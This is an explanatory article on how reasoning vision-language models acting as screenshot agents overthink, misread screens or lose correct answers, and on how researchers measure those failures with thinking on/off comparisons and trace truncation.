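# How Reasoning Vision-Language Models Overthink Screenshots and Reach Wrong Conclusions

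## What it means to overthink a screenshot

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. An encoder converts each image into tokens, the small units that language models read and write, and the model reads these alongside the text. Developers use such models as screenshot agents, programs that operate software by looking at pictures of the screen and issuing clicks, drags and keystrokes. Many of these agents write a passage of reasoning before each action. The practice came from text-only models. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing out intermediate steps had helped those models with arithmetic, commonsense and logical tasks.

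The same habit sometimes backfires when an agent reads a screenshot. The agent may misread something in the image, then add support for the misreading as it reasons. Or it may read the image correctly at first, then replace that reading with a wrong one. People call both overthinking, but they are different failures and probably need different remedies.

### From pixels to a click

The outer loop of a screenshot agent is short. In OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation, a developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions. The program runs them in order and sends back a capture of the updated screen. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes nearly the same cycle for the Claude models. A single response may include a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot, so the model can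 choose several actions from one screenshot.

Each turn of the loop starts with encoding the image. The open-weight Qwen models, for example, have three parts: a vision encoder, a small merging network and a large language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes the stages in the later Qwen3.8. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Layers of a neural network then pass information between the patches. Finally, the merging network combines each block of two by two patches into one token, which carries its row and column in the image.

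One token therefore represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens for Qwen3-VL as roughly height × width / (16 × 16 × 4). A screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels yields 40 columns and 22 full rows, or 880 tokens. That is coarse for a screen full of small controls, and shrinking the screenshot beforehand makes it coarser. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display that shrinks to about 5 pixels when the developer scales the screenshot down to 1280 by 720. On a Qwen-style grid, that checkbox would fill about a fortieth of the area one token covers.

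The model then writes, one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, put this in a formula. Let x be what the agent has in front of it (the instruction, the current screenshot and whatever history it keeps), z the reasoning and a the action. Then

π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. It first produces reasoning from the input, and then an action from the input and the reasoning together.

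The second factor contains both x and z. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) point out in *Seeing Is Not Checking* that the screenshot stays in context while the model reasons, so the evidence against a false sentence is available up to the last word. But the model may add thousands of tokens of its own reasoning to the 880 image tokens, and every sentence it writes, true or false, becomes part of the input for the next. Whether the model still uses the screenshot after writing that much is a separate and harder question.

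A screenshot may not stay in an agent's context across turns. Anthropic's sample loop appends every response and every result to the conversation, but other agents keep less. In one recent set of tests, according to the prompt, the Qwen models may see old screenshots only as a line of text with the words "has been collapsed". Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare three phone agents in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*: AgentCPM-GUI keeps no history, UI-TARS keeps it as a dialogue, and GUI-Owl compresses it. If an agent drops old images but keeps its own earlier text, a misreading can remain in context after the screenshot that would refute it is gone.

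### Thinking variants, and two senses of overthinking

To judge whether a model thought too much, we need to compare it with a version that thought less. The Qwen Team split the last phase of Qwen3-VL's training in two and released a thinking variant, which reasons at length before answering, and an instruct variant, which answers directly. Other models let users turn thinking off, in which case Qwen3.5-9B, for example, starts its turn with an empty thinking block. Claude models have adjustable levels of reasoning effort, from low to max.

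A thinking variant and its instruct sibling have different weights, so a gap between them may come from the training rather than the reasoning. Switching thinking off within one model keeps the weights the same, but it may put the model in a mode that its training hardly covered. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) uses both baselines: the instruct model from before the reasoning-oriented training, and the reasoning model instructed to answer immediately.

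The same authors supply the most useful definition of overthinking. Take one reasoning trace and split it into steps. Cut it after each step, including before the first, and force the model to answer from what it has written so far. Find the earliest cut at which the forced answer is correct. Everything after that point is overthinking, and it comes in two kinds:

- If the full trace also ends in the correct answer, the extra reasoning was merely wasteful. Caldarella and colleagues call this verbose overthinking.
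- If the full trace ends in a wrong answer, the model had the solution within reach and lost it. This is harmful overthinking.

If no cut gives the correct answer, the trace counts as neither. Length alone doesn't determine whether a model overthinks, because it may need all forty steps of a long trace or go wrong at the third step of a short one. The definition is also relative to the model, since one model may need a page of reasoning for a question that another answers with none.

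One weakness of this method is that a forced guess can be right by luck, and cutting a trace in more places makes a lucky guess more likely. On a question with two options, some traces will give the correct answer at some cut without any reasoning that supports it.

### Three routes to a wrong action

This definition of harmful overthinking covers only some of the errors agents make on screens. A reasoning agent can end up making a wrong click in at least three ways.

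In a *defended misreading*, the model misreads something visible at the start, and its later reasoning supports the error. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The task is to pick the one gem that a runner can reach in a maze of light paths between dark walls. Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the Qwen Team, reports a continuous light passage down to the middle gem, where there is an unbroken dark wall. It selects that gem, receives a new screenshot, and reports the same passage again.

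In an *overturned reading*, the model reads the screen correctly and often states the right answer, but then reasons its way to a wrong one. This route best fits the definition of harmful overthinking.

In an *execution gap*, the agent writes down the correct next move but then emits an action that does something else. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the agent decides in its reasoning to tap a visible "+" button but outputs a command to launch an app. In another, it says it will swipe down but swipes up. *HalluClear* (2026) has a similar category for actions that do not follow from the conclusion of the reasoning. It sensibly exempts cases where the coordinates in the reasoning and the action differ slightly but the click still lands on the right element.

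These routes can occur in the same trace. Ding and colleagues also print the reasoning of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on a puzzle about where a sliding crate will land. The model first settles on the teal block, which is wrong. Later in the same step, it works out that the answer is the blue block and writes in capital letters that its conclusion has flipped. It then finds an argument against blue and returns to teal. The trace begins with a misreading, in which the model treats a container three squares long as two squares long, and later includes an overturned correct answer. Someone who cut the trace just after the flip would probably score it as harmful overthinking, but comparing only the first and last answers would show no change.

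### The chair and the dog

A simpler case from the same collection shows an overturned reading from start to finish. The screen shows a 3D room with chairs, toy pickup trucks and dogs on the floor, and the task is to select the two objects that face the same way. The correct pair is a chair at the top left and a dog at the top right, which both face the back wall. A pickup between them points about 36 degrees to the right of that direction.

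Qwen3.8-Max gets this right in its first step. The dog's head is at the top, so the dog faces the wall. The model reasons that if the chair faced the viewer, its seat would be visible in front of the backrest. Only legs are visible there, so the chair faces the wall too. The trace then gives the answer, with coordinates for both clicks, and lists pressing Verify as the next action.

The model does not submit that answer. By step eight, it is comparing the width of this chair's backrest with that of another chair nearer the front, and it gets 52 against 64 (the trace gives no unit). It concludes that the backrest is about 80% as wide as it should be, so the chair must be turned, and puts its direction at north-east. A sliver of green on the right-hand side, which the model takes for the seat, seems to support this. A chair facing north-east would pair with the pickup, so the model selects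 those two and fails.

The chair looked narrower than the one it was compared with because it stood farther from the camera, not because it was turned. The mistake is instructive because the arithmetic is correct. The apparent width of a flat board depends on both its angle and its distance, roughly as cos θ / d, and a single ratio cannot separate the two. A ratio of 52 to 64 fits a board turned by about 36 degrees at the same distance, but it fits an unturned board 1.23 times as far away equally well. The pickup also happened to be at 36 degrees, so the wrong explanation gave an angle that matched another object's.

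Comparing the heights of the two backrests would have exposed the error, because a turned board keeps its apparent height, whereas a distant one looks smaller in both directions. The model doesn't make that comparison in any of the excerpts that Ding and colleagues print. In its first step, it had checked whether the seat was visible, which was a cruder test but a better one for this purpose.

### Why the final answer is not enough

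The agent's selection of the chair and the pickup could have come from any of the three routes. The model might have misjudged the chair's direction from the start and never revised that judgment. It might have found the right pair and then abandoned it, which is what happened. Or its reasoning might have ended on the chair and the dog while the click went to the pickup. The puzzle's checker tests the final state of the page, so it returns the same failure in each case.

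The difference affects how to repair the agent. Stopping earlier would have fixed the chair and dog examples but not the maze, where the first answer was also wrong. For execution gaps, Cai and colleagues warn that a training method that penalises the whole response for a wrong action also penalises the correct plan inside it.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning supported it. Dong and colleagues separately score whether each step's action is right and whether its reasoning implies the right action. They call it a reasoning gap when the action is right but the reasoning pointed to a different one.

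Researchers use several methods to study how a model reaches its final answer, and each provides different information. The simplest is to run the same tasks with and without reasoning, as in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025). Comparing the results task by task identifies losses (tasks solved without reasoning but failed with it) and gains (the reverse). Only this method directly measures whether reasoning helps overall, but it doesn't show how a loss happened. Cutting off a reasoning trace at successive points, as Caldarella and colleagues do, identifies correct readings that the model later overturned, though some of the early correct answers may be lucky guesses.

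Defended misreadings have to be studied by experiment, because in an ordinary trace a model may cling to a misreading simply since it cannot see the image any better. Lyu and colleagues therefore take questions that the model answers correctly on its own and insert one false sentence about the image at the start of its reasoning, leaving the image unchanged. They count the result as recovery if the model still gives the true answer, and as adoption if it gives the answer the false sentence implies. As a control, they insert a neutral sentence in the same place. This test is more controlled than an ordinary trace but less realistic, because the model did not make the mistake itself.

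Comparing the model's plan with its action tests for an execution gap. The action may differ from the plan in its type or its target, a distinction that *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) draws in its taxonomy of failures. Cai and colleagues hold a written plan fixed while the model generates only the action, so any error must have occurred after the reasoning ended.

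Another method, which produced the chair and dog examples, is to read what failing agents wrote and look for the decisive wrong belief, the one mistaken reading or assumption that determined the failure. This method gives the fullest view of how a real attempt unfolds. But it relies on the written reasoning being accurate, and execution gaps show that an agent's behaviour can differ from its reasoning. Partly for that reason, some researchers also measure what happens inside the model, such as how much attention it gives to the relevant part of the image while it writes.

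## Screen tasks with thinking switched on and off

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2026; first released in 2025) compared six pairs of models with thinking on and off. On most phone tasks, thinking changed the score by a few points at most, but on some tests of locating a button, it cut accuracy by more than half. These large drops, which make thinking look harmful, partly reflect how the tests were set up.

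### Six pairs of models

Two of the pairs use commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others use the open-weight models AgentCPM-GUI-8B, GLM-4.5V, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because the same model ran with thinking off and then with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking. For Gemini, Zhang and colleagues compared the base model with a separate experimental release.

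Both commercial models date from early 2025. Anthropic has released many models since, most recently the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Computer use has changed a lot in that time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released earlier in 2026, lists computer use among the largest gains over Fable 5.

Zhang and colleagues used three benchmarks. The first was the mobile portion of ScreenSpot, which tests grounding by giving the model a screenshot and an instruction and having it output the position of the right element. The second, AndroidControl, consists of recorded phone sessions. The model chooses an action for one step at a time, and the benchmark compares it with the recorded action. The third, AndroidWorld, has 116 tasks on a live Android system. The agent acts until it finishes or fails, and then a program checks the state of the app.

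### Losses and gains

On ScreenSpot, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to give the target's bounding box as fractions of the screen's width and height, such as [0.08, 0.688, 0.92, 0.735]. The published percentages fit a test of 502 items. The base model got 252 of them right and the thinking version got 108, with 71 in common. The thinking version therefore missed 181 items that the base model got right (a loss of 36.06%) and got 37 right that the base model missed (a gain of 7.37%). Overall, accuracy fell by the difference, 28.7 points.

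The same subtraction can hide large changes in which items a model gets right. When Gemini had to give the box in pixels, turning thinking on lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 75 correct items to 68. But only 17 items were correct both times, so with thinking on, Gemini lost 58 correct answers and gained 51. The table gives losses and gains for both commercial models, as percentages of all tasks in each set-up.

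| Benchmark and set-up | Gemini losses | Gemini gains | Claude losses | Claude gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, normalized box | 36.1 | 7.4 | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| ScreenSpot, pixel box | 11.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ScreenSpot, centre point | 35.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| AndroidControl, task instruction | 8.4 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| AndroidControl, step instruction | 5.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| AndroidControl, task and step | 6.8 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
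| AndroidControl, task and past actions | 9.2 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| AndroidWorld, M3A agent, set-of-mark | 12.2 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| AndroidWorld, M3A agent, accessibility tree | 10.4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| AndroidWorld, T3A agent, accessibility tree | 12.3 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 9.5 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as two real effects that cancel out, with reasoning helping on some tasks and hurting on others. They may be right, but chance would produce much the same pattern. If the successes of Gemini's two versions on the pixel-box items were independent, the versions would share about 10 correct items, not far below the actual 17. Perhaps neither version could do the task reliably in that format. Running one version twice would settle this by showing how many outcomes change when the setup stays the same, but the paper reports no such rerun.

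### The format of the answer

The output format mattered more than thinking did. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet located 27.5% of ScreenSpot targets with normalized boxes, 6.4% with centre points and 2.8% with pixel boxes. A model that completes more than half of AndroidWorld's tasks can probably find more than one target in 36. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier Claude computer-use model at 83.0% on the full ScreenSpot benchmark, which includes desktop and web screens. Claude probably recognised many of the elements it missed in these tests but gave their positions in a format it handled badly.

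If so, thinking affects accuracy partly by changing how the model writes coordinates. Claude's results on the same set of screens fit this, since thinking lowered its accuracy by 16.1 points with normalized boxes, left it unchanged with pixel boxes and raised it by 8.6 points with centre points. A general tendency to misread images while reasoning would not lower accuracy in one answer format and raise it in another.

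Gemini fell by 28.7 and 29.7 points in the two normalized formats, too much for chance to explain. The open-weight models, which ran with prompts closer to their own training data, changed much less. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost 7.8 points, and the other three changed by between −2.1 and +1.1 points.

Almost all the ScreenSpot losses were due to wrong coordinates. The model may have chosen the wrong element, or chosen the right one and given its position inaccurately. The score doesn't distinguish between these errors, so the losses are not clear evidence of a perception error.

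### Phone tasks

AndroidControl gives the agent more help by including a text description of the elements and their bounding boxes in the input, so the model can copy a position instead of estimating it from pixels. Grounding errors almost disappeared in this setting. AndroidControl is therefore a fairer test of choosing the next action, but a weaker test of whether thinking makes the model worse at reading screenshots.

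On this benchmark, thinking raised accuracy by 0.75% on average across the models and prompts. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 4.4. The largest rise was for Claude with a prompt that gave only the instruction for the current step, such as "Click on the search icon".

The models diverged much more on AndroidWorld, where Zhang and colleagues tried three agent designs. One uses set-of-mark prompts, which draw numbered labels on the screen so the model can name a label instead of a position. The other two use the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen. Claude improved in all three designs, by 6.3 points on average and by 9.5 points with set-of-mark prompts, where it reached 64.7%. GLM-4.5V also improved in all three, by 2.6 to 7.8 points. Gemini fell by just under 3 points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 1.7 to 6.9 points,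 and Qwen3-VL-4B by 8.6 to 22.4.

With 116 tasks, a change of a few percentage points is only a few tasks. If thinking made no difference, a task whose outcome changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With set-of-mark prompts, Claude gained 12 tasks and lost 1. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 times in 1,000, so this improvement is probably real. Claude's other two results, 13 gains against 7 losses and 11 against 6, are much less convincing, because chance would produce splits at least as uneven a quarter to a third of the time. Gemini's 40 losses and 30 gains over the three designs are also weak evidence that thinking hurts its performance.

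The 22.4-point drop for Qwen3-VL-4B is a net loss of 26 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. With thinking on, the success rate fell on both complex and easy tasks, dropping from 36% to 10% on the easy ones. Zhang and colleagues link the drop to the model getting stuck in repetitive reasoning. This is a failure of the thinking mode, but it counts as harmful overthinking in Caldarella and colleagues' sense only if the model had the right action at some point and then lost it. The Qwen Team had reported better results for its thinking variants than for its instruct ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own prompts and output formats may explain the discrepancy.

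With set-of-mark prompts, Claude's improvement from thinking came almost entirely from easy tasks, where success rose from 40% to 56%. Success barely changed on medium tasks and stayed at 16% on hard ones, where a thousand tokens of thinking apparently could not fix the main problem.

### Sixty-seven losses

A loss on AndroidControl means that the thinking model's action didn't match the recording, but the action may still have been correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore read by hand the reasoning behind all 67 of Claude's AndroidControl losses across the four prompts.

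They attributed 50 of the 67, about 75%, to the benchmark. In 32 of these, the action might well have worked, but the benchmark accepted only the recorded one. For example, one instruction is to click the search icon on a Pinterest screen that has a search icon at the top and a Search tab at the bottom. Without thinking, Claude clicks the icon. With thinking, it first chooses the icon, then finds the tab and clicks that instead. The benchmark marks this as a failure, although either click would open the search.

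This trace meets the definition of harmful overthinking because the model had the expected answer and then reasoned its way to one that the benchmark rejects. But the rejected answer would still work for a person who wants to search Pinterest. Faults in the answer key carry over into measures of overthinking, and they can be serious on phone screens, where several buttons often lead to the same place.

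Another 10 losses arose because the agent saw only one screen, and 8 because the instruction was vague. Some of these labels are debatable. In one case, the task was to create a presentation in Google Slides from a flash card template for an anniversary. The screen shows a presentation made from such a template, with Spanish vocabulary on it, and the recorded answer is that the task is complete. Claude gives that answer without thinking, but with thinking it notices the Spanish theme and decides to add a slide. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the static input, because the agent cannot see how the presentation got there. One could just as well call it overthinking, since the model gave the expected answer from the same input without thinking. If all 10 single-screen losses were attributed to the model instead, its share of the losses would rise from 25% to 40%.

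Only 7 of the 67, or 10.5%, involved a misunderstanding of the screen. On an eBay page, for instance, Claude treated the text of an existing search and the search box as one element, and clicked in the wrong place. In 6 more, the response contradicted the reasoning. When asked to find and open a recipe for Scotch eggs, the agent concluded in its reasoning that it should click on the recipe, but declared the task complete in its response. A shorter trace might not have prevented this execution gap. The last 4 included wrong positions and an action that the agent did not have.

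Each prompt covered about 500 steps, so the 7 misunderstandings occurred in about 2,000 decisions. Over the same decisions, thinking gained Claude 113 steps. Zhang and colleagues audited only the losses, however, and the gains may be inflated. If a strict answer key counted good actions as losses, it may also have counted some equally good actions by the model without thinking as failures. Still, these results are poor support for the idea that thinking makes a model misread phone screens, at least when the agent has a text description to check against.

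### Limits on thinking

Switching thinking on or off is a crude comparison, since a little thinking might help even if a lot hurts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a newer open-weight model, GLM-4.6V, on AndroidControl with different limits on its reasoning tokens. Accuracy was 70.3% with no thinking and 71.6% with a budget of 128 tokens. It fell to 71.0% at 256 tokens and to 70.4% both at 512 tokens and with no limit. They conclude that a small budget helps and that longer reasoning may distract the agent.

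The curve is plausible, but it spans only 1.2 points, and the paper gives neither a sample size nor error bars for the test. Suppose the budget changed the outcome on 6.4% of steps, as thinking did for Claude with the same kind of instruction. With 500 steps, the difference between two budgets would have a margin of error of about ±2.2 points, so a 1.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing that gap from chance would take roughly 1,700 steps. The best of five budgets will also tend to look better than it is, because its top score is partly due to luck.

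The run with unlimited thinking scored 0.09 points higher than the run without thinking, which suggests that extra thinking barely helped this model on these tasks. Even at face value, the test gives no sign that long thinking is worse than none.

All these tests also involved little thinking by current standards. Claude's average output on ScreenSpot rose from 37.6 tokens to 238.5, and the increase on the other two benchmarks was three- to fourfold. An agent that writes a few hundred tokens has much less opportunity to abandon a correct reading than one that writes thousands.

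### Does longer reasoning harm grounding?

The case against thinking looks strongest in grounding. Finding the "Send" button takes recognition more than inference, so a model may have little to reason about. Zhou and colleagues studied InfiGUI-R1-3B, a small model trained to reason before it gives a position. On ScreenSpot, its accuracy fell as its reasoning grew longer, and it fell more for text targets than for icons.

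They also compared the amount of text with the amount of image. For each example, they calculated

text ratio = (n_ins + n_think) / (n_img + n_ins + n_think)

where n_ins is the number of tokens in the instruction, n_think the number in the reasoning and n_img the number in the image. They grouped examples with similar numbers of image tokens, then split each group by text ratio. The half with relatively more text had lower accuracy. Accuracy also rose with the number of image tokens, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that grounding depends on visual detail more than on written reasoning.

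A model may write more when the target is hard to find, and it will also miss hard targets more often. Difficulty could therefore account for the whole relationship if Zhou and colleagues sorted the model's answers by length afterwards rather than making it reason for longer. They don't state which they did. The text ratio has the same weakness, and it also counts the instruction, so an example with a long, complicated instruction would fall in the high-text half even if the model reasoned no more than usual.

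The reasoning was also short, with InfiGUI-R1-3B averaging 107 to 114 tokens per answer. If a screenshot took 880 tokens and the instruction 20, 100 tokens of reasoning would be a tenth of the total. So little text could still interfere with the image, but a correlation is weak evidence that it does.

Training can also link length to error. Many of these agents learn through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each answer's contribution by its length. With a penalty of 1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens is penalised 0.01 per token, while one of 400 tokens is penalised only 0.0025. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model this way, its wrong answers grew longer and its correct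 ones shorter. In such a model, longer answers would be wrong more often even if the extra length didn't cause the errors. InfiGUI-R1 used a different algorithm, so this may not explain its results.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GUI-G1-3B, a model without a reasoning step. It reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot, against 87.5% for InfiGUI-R1-3B, with about a third as many output tokens and 17,000 training examples instead of 32,000. This is good evidence that a small model can ground well without thinking first. It is weaker evidence that thinking does harm, because Zhou and colleagues also changed the reward, removed the division by length and gave more weight to difficult examples. In a smaller experiment, each of the last two changes alone raised accuracy by about one point.

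The advantage also shrinks on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of high-resolution professional software, where GUI-G1-3B, the model without thinking, scored 37.1% and InfiGUI-R1-3B scored 35.7%. GUI-G1-3B did better on computer-aided design, scientific and office software. InfiGUI-R1-3B did better on development and creative software, and on operating systems, where it led by 29.6% to 16.1%. These mixed results suggest that reasoning does not always hurt grounding.

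### More effort on harder puzzles

The best evidence that more thinking helps comes from newer models and tasks that demand more inference. Ding and colleagues ran four models on all 125 TuringSpace puzzles at every level of reasoning effort each model offers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest level and 74.4% at its highest. GPT-6 Astra rose from 67.2% to 83.2%, and GPT-6 Sol from 28.8% to 52.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed little, staying between 29.6% and 33.6%.

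The sweep used a single random seed, so it tested only one instance of each puzzle. Still, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 56 more of the 125 puzzles, a gain of 45 points, and Astra gained 16 points. When Ding and colleagues ran the models on three seeds at a fixed effort, the standard deviation of the success rate was 4.7 points for Sonnet and 1.7 for Astra. Luck in the choice of instances cannot plausibly explain gains this large. By the same measure, the small changes in Gemini 3.8 Flash's results are indistinguishable from noise.

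These effects are far larger than any benefit Zhang and colleagues found. One likely reason is the puzzles. To pick out two objects that face the same way, a model has to work out directions in a 3D scene and compare them, whereas many recorded phone steps only require it to find a named button. The models are also more than a year newer, and their developers may have trained them to make better use of long reasoning. Because both the tasks and the models changed, it is unclear how much each contributed. Newer training does not guarantee a benefit, since Gemini's results stayed flat.

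The sweep also differs from an on/off test because its lowest setting may still include some thinking, so it measures the value of more thinking over less. Higher effort settings can also lead a model to try more moves and look at more screenshots, so some of the benefit on an interactive puzzle could come from the extra looking. Ding and colleagues did run one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking fully on and off, but it solved 9 attempts out of 375 with thinking and 6 without, which is too few to compare.

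Harmful overthinking may well occur even in a model that benefits greatly from thinking overall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 37 puzzles at the lowest effort and failed 32 at the highest. Ding and colleagues report only totals for each effort level, so anywhere from none to all of those 32 could be puzzles it had solved with less thinking. In their separate study of failed attempts, the long reasoning was often a defense of an early misreading.

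### Why the models that think most do worst

Ding and colleagues also compared ten models, nearly all at medium effort, and found that those that thought more tended to solve fewer puzzles, which seems to contradict the sweep. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's average thinking tokens per attempt and its success rate was r = −0.75 (p = 0.01). GPT-6 Astra used 319 thinking tokens per attempt and solved 74.1%, while Kimi K3 used 24,015, about 75 times as many, and solved 32.0%.

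This correlation does not show that thinking harms performance, because the models compared also differ in size, training and visual ability. A model with poor vision may write pages of reasoning and still fail where a model with better vision needs only a few sentences. The poor vision would then cause both the long reasoning and the failure, and the model might do even worse if it reasoned less.

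Some of the negative correlation could arise because failed attempts last longer. The token count is a total for the whole attempt, which may run to 50 steps. A model that solves a puzzle on its third step stops there, while one that makes a wrong move may continue for many more steps.

The sweep avoids the main problem by varying effort within each model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all succeeded more often with more effort, even though across the group, models that think more do worse. The two results are compatible, but the within-model result is the one that matters for deciding whether to turn thinking up.

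Ding and colleagues propose that strong models differ from weaker ones in how much more they think about hard puzzles than easy ones. They ranked the puzzles by how often the ten models failed them, then divided each model's thinking on the hardest quarter by its thinking on the easiest quarter. This ratio was 2.3 for GPT-6 Astra, 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 1.9 for Gemini 4 Argon and 1.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was at most 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The ratio correlates strongly with success (r = 0.82).

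This ratio probably reflects a model's success on the puzzles as well as its good judgement in thinking harder about harder ones. A strong model finishes the easy puzzles quickly, which raises the ratio, while a weak model may struggle even with those and so think at length about everything. There are exceptions, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which had the second-highest ratio reported but solved only 44.5% of the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spread its thinking almost evenly across the puzzles at medium effort, yet it gained more than any other model in the sweep when its effort was raised.

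## Still-image tests of longer reasoning

In a still-image test, a model answers one question about one picture, so researchers can control the test more tightly than they can with an agent on a live phone. But hard questions still lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, the same problem that weakened the grounding results.

In *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the same pictures at five sizes, from 128 to 2,048 pixels a side, and had it classify the main object in each. The model reasoned longer as the pictures got smaller. Accuracy was lowest at the two smallest sizes and highest at 512 to 1,024 pixels. The long reasoning may be a symptom of poor vision rather than the cause of the errors.

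To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, researchers have to compare different amounts of reasoning on the same question. They can force the model to reason for a chosen length or cut one finished trace at successive points.

### Cutting one trace

Caldarella and colleagues cut the reasoning traces of five open-weight models on six benchmarks. AI2D tests diagram reading. MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse contain mostly math problems with figures, and MMStar and VMCBench contain more general questions about images.

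A program makes the cuts at line breaks. At each cut, it adds a sentence saying that the answer has suddenly become clear, then opens a box for the model to fill with its final answer. A second model extracts that answer for comparison with the correct one.

Let A_full be the model's accuracy after its full reasoning, and A_any the share of questions that it gets right at one cut or more, counting the full trace as the last cut. Then

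rate of harmful overthinking = A_any − A_full

On average, models gave a wrong final answer to about 10% of all questions after an earlier cut in their reasoning had given the right one. The rate was 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D and 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision. These cases made up a larger share of errors. For example, VL-Rethinker got 16.4% of the AI2D questions wrong, and an earlier cut had given the right answer in more than two-fifths of those cases.

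In the same results, reasoning helped R1-VL far more on MathVerse than on AI2D, even though harmful overthinking was twice as common on MathVerse. With no reasoning, R1-VL answered 79.6% of the AI2D questions correctly. It first got another 8.5% right at some later cut, but it finished wrong on 7.8% that it had got right at some point, so the full reasoning raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points. On MathVerse, it started at 26.2%, first got another 42.3% right at later cuts, and finished wrong on 15.7% that it had got right at some point, for a net rise of 26.6 points.

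Some of the early correct answers must be luck. If a model guessed at random on a four-option question, independently at each of five cuts and again at the end, it would be right at one or more cuts but wrong at the end 57% of the time. In practice, luck has much less effect than this calculation suggests, because answers at neighbouring cuts depend on nearly the same text and mostly repeat each other.

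Caldarella and colleagues also point out that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that models solved at some cut, the harmful share was 0.11 for multiple choice and 0.24 for free-form answers, the opposite of what luck would produce. The argument is good but not decisive, because the free-form questions may be harder and have longer traces, which would give more cuts.

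They also found that once a model has reached a correct answer, the probability that it is still correct falls as it keeps reasoning, and levels off at about 0.2 after roughly 100 more steps. This decline is less alarming than it looks, because the difficulty of the problems may explain much of it. Only traces that continue for 100 more steps count toward the figure at that point. R1-VL's traces on MathVerse, which are among the longer ones, average 46 steps in total, so a model that goes on for another 100 is probably struggling.

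### What goes wrong after the right answer

A model can switch between right and wrong answers several times in one trace. Caldarella and colleagues look for the error that decided the outcome by comparing the full trace with the last truncated version that still gives the correct answer. The reasoning after that cut should contain the error that made the final answer wrong. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, receives both versions, the correct answer and usually the image, and labels the main error as visual, calculation or logical.

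In one visual error, a model reaches the correct count of six in a puzzle about bricks. It then wrongly writes that two bricks are missing on the right-hand side, and correct arithmetic from that mistake gives five. In a logical error, a model correctly answers that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It later changes the answer to herring, although it explains that herring would increase.

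The judge labelled 4,842 harmful traces. The table gives the lowest and highest share of each error among the five models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Visual | Calculation | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 45.3–64.5 | 0.0–1.7 | 35.5–53.7 |
| MMStar | 46.5–63.8 | 2.9–9.9 | 33.3–46.0 |
| VMCBench | 45.0–50.0 | 5.3–16.7 | 33.3–47.5 |
| MathVision | 37.2–73.8 | 4.8–14.0 | 21.4–53.5 |
| MathVista | 33.3–59.1 | 6.8–19.0 | 34.1–47.6 |
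| MathVerse | 18.0–38.4 | 11.1–20.6 | 49.2–70.9 |

Visual errors were the most common kind for all five models on MMStar, so a model that has read an image well enough to answer correctly can misread it later in the same trace. Logical errors were the most common for all five on MathVerse. Calculation errors were not the most common for any model on any benchmark.

The exact shares are less reliable, because the judge had to choose a category even when the cause was unclear, and the logical category includes any change of answer that lacks a visual or numerical reason. If a model guessed right by luck and then dropped the guess, the judge still had to assign the change to an error category.

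Harmful overthinking also occurs without images. On GPQA and AIME 2025, text-only tests of science and mathematics, two language models reached the right answer and then lost it on 20% to 33% of the questions. Their traces averaged 125 to 514 steps, so they had many more chances to lose it.

### Forcing a length

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* that longer reasoning makes models rely less on the image, a hypothesis known as visual forgetting. They first compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five perception benchmarks, every reasoning model hallucinated (described things the image doesn't show) more than its base model. Models that learned from written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning hallucinated more than those trained with reinforcement learning alone.

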